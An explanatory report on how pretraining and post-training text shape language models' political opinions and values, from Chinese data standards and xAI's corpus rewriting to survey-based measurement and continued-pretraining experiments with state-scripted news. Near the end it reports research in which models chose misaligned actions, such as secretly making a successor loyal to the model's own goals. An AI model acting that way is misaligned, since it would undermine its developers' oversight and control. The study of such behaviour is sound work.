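China has written rules about viewpoints into its technical standards. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, told developers to assess each source before collecting from it and to reject any source with more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" information. A national standard with the same title (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) has been in force since 1 November 2025 and keeps the rule. "Illegal and unhealthy" information mainly means 29 kinds of content, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The others include harming the national image, but also pornography, gender discrimination, defamation and breach of copyright.

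A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or a whole dataset, so the rule can exclude an entire community. Suppose a forum has 100,000 threads, and 6,000 of them contain listed content. A developer who follows the standard must reject the other 94,000 too, even if they are all about cooking. If only 4,000 did, the developer could keep the forum and filter out those threads. If a developer treats Reddit's domain as one source, a few large subreddits could disqualify all the others, and pornography alone might be enough.

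Text from an acceptable source must still go through a filter. The standard's assessment guide calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the developer should update weekly. The list should include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks under the heading "socialist core values", such as separatism and harm to the national interest. Like any blocklist, it treats a text that promotes separatism the same as one that condemns it in the same words. People then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be free of listed content.

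The 2024 document also banned the use of any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. The training-data requirements in the 2025 standard do not repeat this ban, but developers who use text from outside mainland China must still combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. Neither document specifies a proportion.

The newer standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, is officially voluntary, and its catalogue entry lists it as "recommended". But it supports the official registration of AI services that can influence public opinion, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to comply. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are while Chinese companies compete to release models quickly. The standards also don't record how much text developers have rejected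 because of them.

### xAI's plan to rewrite its corpus

Elon Musk has proposed changing text instead of removing it. On 20 June 2025 he posted that his company xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retrain Grok on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge*). He also asked users of X, his social network, to send in "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*).

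That September, Musk said Grok would look at a page, identify what was true, partly true, false or missing, and write a corrected version. TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presents this as a way to clean up training data, including books and websites. Fortune (2025) instead describes it as something Grok does when it answers users, which would leave the training corpus unchanged.

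Rewriting text in a corpus can change a model's default answers more than deleting it. In the earlier example, 830 of 1,000 posts about homeowners' associations were hostile. Deleting half of the hostile posts leaves 415 hostile posts out of 585, or 71 percent. Rewriting that half as friendly posts leaves 415 out of 1,000, or 42 percent. The rewritten corpus would still contain 1,000 posts, with no sign that 415 of their authors had held the opposite opinion.

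Some of the changes would surely be improvements, because web pages contain many factual errors. But people in political arguments accuse each other of leaving out context, and here a single model would decide what counts as "missing context" on every page. Any bias in the model would spread into text by authors who do not share it.

It is unclear whether xAI has carried out the plan. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (July 2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. xAI also reports using synthetic data, which is generated by models. This data could include rewritten encyclopedia pages, but it could just as well be practice problems in mathematics.

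Grok 5 was still unreleased on 7 December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). In August, Musk said that its training would include all the data his rocket company, SpaceX, had produced over 25 years, with the aim of making it the world's best AI engineer. SpaceX had acquired xAI in February, Bloomberg Government reported in *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

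California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, including how they processed it and whether they used synthetic data. xAI has sued to overturn the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. The case was before an appeals court in July 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

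## Whose answers models give, and how closely they match the corpus

Filters and viewpoint rules change a corpus, but most people notice only if the model's answers change too. To find out whose opinions those answers resemble, researchers usually give the model a questionnaire that people have already filled in and compare its answers with theirs.

### Scoring a model against a population

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, an early and influential test of this kind. The test has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people over 65.

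The members of a group disagree, so the group's answer to a question is a set of percentages. To get comparable percentages from a model, Santurkar and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter as the next token. They then calculated the 1-Wasserstein distance, *W*, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the list of answers, to turn the model's percentages into the group's. For a question with *N* answers, the score is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

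Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across four answers. If a model always gives the most popular one, *W* is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, and the score is 0.67. If a model gives each answer a probability of 25 percent, *W* is 0.5 and the score is 0.83. A model with no information about the group can therefore score higher than one that correctly predicts the group's most popular answer.

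This makes the results harder to interpret than they seem. The table shows scores for three of the nine models. The first two are base models, and OpenAI trained the third, text-davinci-003, further on human feedback.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
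| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The model trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003, is closer to liberals than to conservatives, while the base models are very slightly closer to conservatives. But text-davinci-003 is also further than davinci from every group, including the very liberal. It tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Although ada is far smaller than davinci, it has the best score of all nine models with all five groups, probably because it spread its probability more evenly. The differences between groups within a column are therefore more informative than the differences between models.

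Santurkar and colleagues also found that all the models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly. The political lean wasn't uniform, since text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers about religion.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Its similarity measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, ignores the order of the answers, so "agree" and "disagree strongly" count as equally far from "agree strongly". The paper tested one model from Anthropic, whose answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European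 and South American countries.

The model's answers were closest to those of Americans but could still differ greatly from them. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model assigned a probability of 1.35 percent to the economy, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from Russia would answer. Its answers moved towards Russian ones overall, but sometimes moved much too far. About 31 percent of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8 percent of the time by default and 73.9 percent of the time when answering as a Russian. When the questions were in Russian but didn't name the country, its answers stayed closer to American opinion than to Russian.

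### Models on a map of the world's values

Those models are long obsolete, but newer studies still use the World Values Survey, which has covered about 100 countries since 1981. Researchers often summarise its results on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise autonomy and tolerance. A country's position depends on only ten indicators, listed in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026). They include the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable.

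*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) describes one way to place models and people on the same map, using the same calculation for both. Each answer's score is the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the average survey respondent, with higher scores meaning more secular or more self-expressive. The position on each axis is the average score of the relevant answers.

In June 2026 The Economist reported how 25 models answered the survey. *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's summary of that article, reports that most of the models were in the self-expression half of the map. The chart shows them clustered in the secular corner of that half, far from most countries. Grok was an exception, with more traditional answers.

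If the models had absorbed average American values, they should be elsewhere on the map. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the United States is strongly self-expressive but more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies. Tunguz suggests that models imitate a college-educated American online. That explanation would fit the over-representation of graduates among Reddit users, but post-training could also have pushed the models in this direction, and we cannot tell which from their positions on the map.

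A model's country of origin and developer predicted its position poorly. OpenAI's GPT-4o had almost the same position as R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but R1 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. Tunguz attributes the similarity to shared training data and the difference to post-training. This is plausible, but each axis depends on so few questions that a different answer about God or abortion could change a model's position substantially.

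Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, looked for American values by asking an early base version of GPT-3 to summarise texts from several cultures. They ran the tests between June and October 2021, so the results describe an older model than the paper's date suggests. The summaries turned Australia's firearms policy into a threat to liberty, Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into a case for immigration control, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminism into dating advice based on gender stereotypes. They better preserved the values in United Nations and UNESCO documents, which Johnson and colleagues attributed to wording that many countries had negotiated.

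On the English-language web, a passage about Australian gun laws may well be followed by an American argument about liberty, and a base model would continue it the same way. In that respect, these outputs are more direct evidence about a corpus than a modern assistant's survey answers. But the researchers chose texts that conflict with mainstream American values and interpreted the outputs by reading them, so the examples can't show how often the model shifted toward American values. The values in United Nations prose may also have survived simply because that prose is formulaic and easy to continue.

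### How much the answers depend on the question

The main objection to these surveys is that a model often gives substantially different answers when researchers ask in another way. All of the surveys assume that its answers would stay roughly the same.

The order of the answer options used to be a serious problem, and still is for small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved a 3.5-billion-parameter model's average answer by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, because the model favoured later options. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian views, found that reversing the order changed the average score across its models by only 0.03. By contrast, an authoritarian system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before the conversation) flipped most of the models from disagreeing to agreeing.

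Wording matters more than order, at least for fine distinctions. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that earlier studies found larger models more consistent than small ones, but that paraphrasing affected all of them. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded a political questionnaire of 62 items. Within each language, the average answers to the old and new versions correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, so the broad pattern largely held. The differences between languages were less reliable, and for some models their direction changed with the wording. A survey may therefore be reliable enough to show that a model favours environmental protection but too crude to show that it is slightly more authoritarian in one language than in another.

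In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how much they would support tweets on a scale from 1 to 5. Changing the wording and reversing the scale moved the ratings by 1.05 points on average, and 29 percent of the ratings changed by more than one point. The researchers made both changes at once, so it's unclear how much of the shift came from the wording.

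Another problem is that OpinionQA measures only a model's most likely first token. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier work showing that this token often doesn't match the answer the model gives when it can reply freely.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models express in short and long answers. They gave ten small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In the short format, a model chose between two actions, and the researchers inferred its values from the choices. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred, and they inferred its values from the order. The two sets of values correlated only weakly, and post-training improved the match modestly.

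This probably overstates the inconsistency, because choosing an action and arranging arguments are different tasks. A person who ranks honesty first might still open with a point about kindness because it's more persuasive. One of the model families, olmo-7b, also ordered its arguments inconsistently when it repeated the same task, which weakens any correlation.

A model's answers shift most with the task it is doing when the question arises. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. For Llama-3.3-70B, they compared every pair of contexts on every trait and found a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37 percent). Paraphrasing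 made a significant difference in 3 of 30 (10 percent). Changing the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, did so in 8 of 150 (5 percent), about what chance would produce.

Broad priorities changed little across these contexts. When the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as a death averted, a sum of money or a nuclear war, their rankings in different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average. The finer trade-offs were less stable. With the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions, but with no task it did so in none. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would exchange for another, and for a typical pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that variation may come from the arithmetic, since a ratio can change greatly when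 either number is close to zero.

Training on next-token prediction should produce this kind of variation, because a model learns to use clues about who is writing, such as the name of the board members' forum in the earlier example. "Write a Reddit post" is a similar clue, and comparisons involving Reddit shifted the outcome rankings 39 percent more than the others did. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from pretraining, though they can't tell whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects. If they're right, a model has learned the values of several communities, and the context helps to select among them. It is then partly a mistake to ask which single community's values the model has learned, and a questionnaire with no context measures only one set of them.

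### What repeated paraphrasing can repair

Researchers often deal with unstable answers by asking many times and averaging. Ceron and colleagues, for example, put each of their 239 political statements in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The last two versions help detect a model that agrees with everything, because it will contradict itself on them.

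Averaging a model's answers over many wordings of a question reduces errors that differ between wordings, but not errors that all the wordings share. Suppose wording typically moves a model's answer by 0.3 points, and having the model write a Reddit post moves it by 0.5. Averaging over 36 independent wordings cuts the error from wording to 0.3/√36 = 0.05 points. The 0.5-point difference remains, because none of the 36 questions asked for a Reddit post.

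An average can also make a model look moderate when it isn't. To cancel the preference for later options, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the scale in half of its samples. A model that always picks the last option then scores 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so it averages 0.5, the same as a model that always picks the middle answer. Researchers need to report how much the answers varied as well as their average.

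Some paraphrases of survey questions change what is being asked. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.6-Sol was given only the incomplete first part of a question, without its answer options. It misinterpreted the question and wrote five new versions that didn't fit the original options. The researchers fixed this by including the options in the request and having a model check that they still made sense with the new wording. Without such a check, a model's opinion may appear to change only because the question did.

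### Counting left and right in three corpora

A model's answers alone can't show where its opinions came from, so Ceron and colleagues also measured the political content of the training text. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families with as little shared training text as possible. They drew a random sample from each corpus, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text, and had two language models jointly label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Documents without a clear lean, including recipes and football reports, counted as neutral.

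| Text | Used for | Left, % | Right, % | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

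Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, but only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents lean either way. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is at most 2.55 in the pretraining corpora. The highest ratios, 4.46 and 6.28, come from the post-training text, where political documents are even rarer.

The labels are good enough to establish the direction of the imbalance but not its exact size. On news articles that people had labelled, the program found 59 percent of the left-leaning ones and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. On web documents chosen for their political content, it found 81 and 89 percent. Since it misses a larger share of left-leaning text, the true ratios could be higher. Correcting for these misses alone would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.3.

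False alarms could matter as much as misses. The program gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral news articles. It must make this mistake less often on ordinary web pages, because it gave a political label to only 6 percent of Dolma 3. But if it mislabelled even 2 percent of the neutral pages, those pages would make up almost a third of the documents it labelled political. Neither test set can rule this out, because neither resembles a random sample of the web.

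Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the politically labelled documents came from. In the three corpora that record web addresses, 80 to 86 percent of the documents they could match to an outlet came from left-leaning ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had classed 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79 percent, as left-leaning.

### Whether the match shows an influence

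To compare corpora with models, Ceron and colleagues used the stance score described earlier, which runs from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). Their document counts for two of the corpora give these scores on the eight policy issues:

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
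| More social welfare | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Budget restraint | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The models' answers follow much the same order as the corpora. Across the eight issues, the correlation between corpus and model is 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia and The Pile. The Pythia result isn't statistically significant, and Pythia gave many invalid answers. The overall average of 0.88 covers seven comparisons, five of which involve versions of Olmo 3, so it depends heavily on one model family.

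With only eight issues, the 95 percent confidence interval for Falcon 2's correlation runs from 0.46 to 0.98. After post-training on example answers, Olmo 3's correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model. Ceron and colleagues take the small increase as a sign that pretraining had already established most of the match, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that there may have been no increase.

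The corpora's similarity is a bigger difficulty. On average, the pretraining corpora's scores correlate with one another at 0.96, and those of RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997. If *A* correlates with *B* at *r* and *B* with *C* at *s*, the correlation between *A* and *C* must lie within √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²)) of *rs*. Falcon 2's answers correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.88, so they must correlate with The Pile at between 0.84 and 0.91. They therefore match The Pile, which Falcon 2 was not trained on, about as well as they match its own corpus, and the correlations can't show which corpus shaped which model.

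They can't even show that any corpus did. Environmental protection and civil rights are more widely popular than budget cuts. The people who wrote the training text and those who wrote or rated example answers for post-training may share these preferences, so a model could learn them from either group. A correlation also doesn't measure the strength of opinions. If a model's stance were twice as strong as its corpus's on every issue, the correlation would still be 1.

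Ceron and colleagues call their result associative and say it does not establish that changing the text would change a model's stance in proportion. They ask developers to document what their corpora contain, rather than arguing for equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text. They consider real neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion the same space could extend to defenses of Nazism. Their recommendation is sensible, because a developer could not use their evidence to predict how much balancing a corpus would change a model's answers.

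## Experiments that change the pretraining text

Researchers can test more directly whether a corpus shapes a model's opinions by changing the text and seeing whether the model's answers change. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so they often train an existing model further on extra text, which is called continued pretraining.

### Models trained on one side's text

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They used a version with only 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They classified a user as a Democrat if the user followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as a Republican if the user followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones.

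The researchers then compared the copies with a survey from April 2020, in which 3,080 Americans rated 30 people and groups, from Joe Biden to labour unions. Each copy completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and another program scored each completion as positive, neutral or negative. The method predicted that Biden would be more popular with the party whose copy had the higher average score. Over five runs, it picked the right party 97.3 percent of the time, or for about 29 of the 30.

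Given "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic copy's most likely next word was "hero", at 10.4 percent. The Republican copy's most likely next word was "liar", at 3.0 percent, but "hero" came third, at 2.1 percent, so their predictions did not simply follow party lines.

The accuracy is less impressive when compared with that of simpler methods. Averaging the sentiment of the real tweets that mention a person's surname gave the right party for 28 of the 30 items. A version of GPT-3 with no extra training also got 28 right when the phrase began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think", but only 25 with three other phrasings. About two thirds of the copies' completions also appeared in the training tweets, so querying the copies was partly an indirect way of searching those tweets. The test also measures only which party is more favourable, not how large the difference is.

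Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tried to measure the size of the change. They continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a small model that learns by filling in blanks rather than predicting the next word. They used six similarly sized collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political subreddits. They first removed posts and articles that a classifier labeled hateful, so the effects come from fairly ordinary partisan text.

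They gave each model the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. This was by far the most striking result. Left-leaning text generally moved models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small:

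| Text used to train RoBERTa further | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Reddit may have had more effect than news because people on Reddit state their opinions outright, as a model must do to answer the questionnaire. Feng and colleagues suspect the shifts were small because there was little extra text compared with the original corpus.

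The measurements were also crude. When prompted to respond to the statement that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, GPT-2 wrote about women entrepreneurs who would not hire a white man. Another program then classified whether such answers agreed with the statement, and the researchers discarded those it classified with low confidence. A change of 0.6 on a 20-point scale could easily come from the wording of the questions.

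### How scripted news spreads through a corpus

The most thorough work on this question is about news that the Chinese government writes or selects. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies that trace this text from the web to the answers of commercial models.

The first study measured how much state-coordinated media reaches a training corpus. The researchers used that term for about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had earlier traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, and counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs and judged that, even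 among the weakest matches, 86 and 95 percent respectively involved copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. A model trained on this corpus therefore gets a much larger share of its information about Chinese politics from the state than 1.64 percent.

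Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64 percent is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts copies of state-coordinated text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia articles only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also counted copies of Wikipedia's text elsewhere, state-coordinated text was still 12 times as common.

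Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still keep most of the matching text. This limits website blocklists like the one behind TildeOpen. Counting pages on state outlets' own sites, as Li and colleagues did, also misses most of the copies.

Developers of commercial models don't publish their corpora, so in the second study the researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the text. They chose the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated documents from other Chinese text, and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

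Memorisation of the state-coordinated phrases is good evidence that the models were trained on this text, though it doesn't show that the text changed the opinions in their output. Official language is full of set phrases, so a model might predict the endings without having been trained on the text. But the state-coordinated phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. Only 6 percent of their openings had a single ending in CulturaX, compared with 44 percent for the ordinary phrases.

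### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested this with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. It had seen very little Chinese, so almost certainly little or no state-coordinated news. The researchers continued its pretraining on three collections of Chinese text, each with a separate copy of the model:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
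- ordinary documents from CulturaX, matched by length, without any that resembled state-coordinated text

They saved each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the first 6,400 contained at most 3.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. They then trained every saved copy, and the original model, on the same few thousand English instructions so that the models could answer questions. They asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether the copy's or the original's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government.

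If the extra text made no difference, the copy should win about half the time. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won almost 80 percent of the time. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Scripted and unscripted news both came from state-controlled newspapers, so the gap between them suggests that the content of the scripts matters as well as the language and the kind of publication.

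However, the researchers matched the topics only roughly. They treated "local politics" as a single category, for example, so the scripted articles may have praised national leaders more often simply because they covered those leaders more often. The researchers acknowledge that some differences in topic remain.

After 64,000 examples, the copies differed in their answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on ordinary web text both answered that it is. The one trained on unscripted news denied it and called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy. But the model trained on web text wasn't more critical of China on every question. Asked whether local elections are fair, it answered yes and described a multi-party system, while the one trained on unscripted news mentioned several problems, including the need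 for government approval of candidates.

The 80 percent win rate measures how often the answers were more favourable, but not by how much. An answer describing elections as "fair" instead of "mostly fair" would count as much as one denying there had ever been a problem. As a check, the researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again produced the largest increase in positive answers.

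Answers to questions about other countries changed much less. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. Repeating the experiment with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. The effect weakened when the researchers translated the instructions for the final training stage into Chinese, so even a small amount of later training can change how much of the effect remains.

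### Looking for the same pattern in commercial models

If state-coordinated text influences commercial models too, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in the two languages. The researchers translated the answers so that the assistants couldn't tell which language each had come from. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance.

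The researchers repeated the test with a language model as the judge. The larger models differed more between the two languages:

| Model | Answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable, % |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus | 88.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 |

The same pattern appeared in the fifth study, which used questions that real people had typed into a ChatGPT interface or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of them mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Only about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in the ChatGPT collection were about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those were requests to write something, such as a school essay, so the model's attitude could end up in text that people hand in or publish.

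A difference between languages could have other causes. Chinese people who write without instruction from the state may still write more favorably about China than people who write in English, and a model that predicts Chinese text accurately would reproduce that difference. Developers' post-training may also differ between languages. The fourth and fifth studies can't separate these explanations, which is why the comparison of scripted with unscripted news is important.

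The sixth study extended the test to 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. In countries with little press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the local language. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in those same languages, so the cause isn't simply that models are more favourable to all governments in some languages. But countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways, and this study can't rule all of them out as causes.

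These tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers have since repeated several of the tests on current models. Messing, a co-author, reports that with these models the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries is −0.89. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every current model in the replication was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases, which Messing had expected because larger models memorise more.

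Of nine current models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, and some of its English answers contained official slogans. State-coordinated text in the corpus could explain part of this, but so could the Chinese rules its developer has to follow, which makes DeepSeek a poor test of the corpus's effect alone.

Together, the six studies are good evidence that state-coordinated text influences commercial models. They show much less about how strong the influence is, because nobody outside the companies can retrain GPT-5.5 without the scripted news and compare the answers.

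### What a small model can show about a large one

The experiment on Llama 2 shows that training on scripted news can change a model's answers, and it shows the direction of the change. The same text probably would not change a commercial model by the same amount, mainly because Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news last.

The homeowners' forum shows why the order of the training text matters. Of the 1,000 posts in the original corpus, 830 are hostile to the associations. Suppose a developer adds 100 posts by board members, of which 20 are hostile. If the developer mixes them in with the rest, 850 of the 1,100 posts are hostile, so the share of hostile posts an ideal predictor would generate falls from 83 to 77 percent. If the model is trained on the new posts last and adapts completely to them, the share falls to 20 percent. Real continued pretraining would probably produce a share between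 these two.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect of order in *Alignment Pretraining*, which studied AI behaviour rather than politics. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the corpus contained about AI systems. They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what its developers want). In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

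With an ordinary corpus, the model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. The researchers then added synthetic documents about AIs that behave well. When they spread these documents throughout training, at about 1 percent of the text, the rate fell to 9 percent. When they instead added a billion tokens at the end of training and made half of them synthetic documents, the rate fell to 0.9 percent, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. Documents about AIs that behave badly also had a larger effect at the end, raising the rate to 73 percent, compared with 51 percent when spread throughout training.

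Continued pretraining can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect the same text would have in its usual place in a corpus. The Llama experiment probably exaggerates this effect for other reasons too. Llama 2's training data contained so little Chinese that few other Chinese accounts of politics could offset the scripted articles. The model also received far less post-training than a commercial assistant.

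A larger model might be less affected by scripted news, because it could learn more precisely when such language tends to appear and keep it out of other answers. But the larger commercial models in the fourth study differed more between Chinese and English, so size alone doesn't seem to remove the effect. The small-model experiments are most useful for testing whether a kind of text has any effect and which of two texts has more. They support little more than a guess about the size of the effect in a commercial model.

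### Removing text or adding it

A developer who dislikes the balance of opinion in a corpus can remove text from one side or add text from the other. Adding often requires changing fewer posts. Board members wrote 100 of the 1,000 posts about homeowners' associations. To double their share to 20 percent, a developer could delete 500 of the residents' 900 posts or add 125 posts by board members. If the deleted and added posts are typical of their forums, both changes lower the share of hostile posts to 76 percent, but deletion removes half of the corpus.

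More generally, raising a group's share of the corpus from *p* to *q* requires adding text by that group equal to (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *q*) of the corpus, or removing other text equal to (*q* − *p*)/*q* of it. Raising a share from 0.1 percent to 1 percent requires adding less than 1 percent or removing 90 percent. The case for adding text is stronger for smaller groups, if enough of their text exists.

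Tice and colleagues directly compared removing text with adding it. To remove text, they used a blocklist that deleted nearly everything about AI, around 9 percent of the corpus, and repeated other documents to make up the length. To add text, they used the synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the scenarios in the first set of questions but not the second.

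| Change to the corpus | First set, % | Second set, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Removed text about AI | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9.2 | 5.9 |
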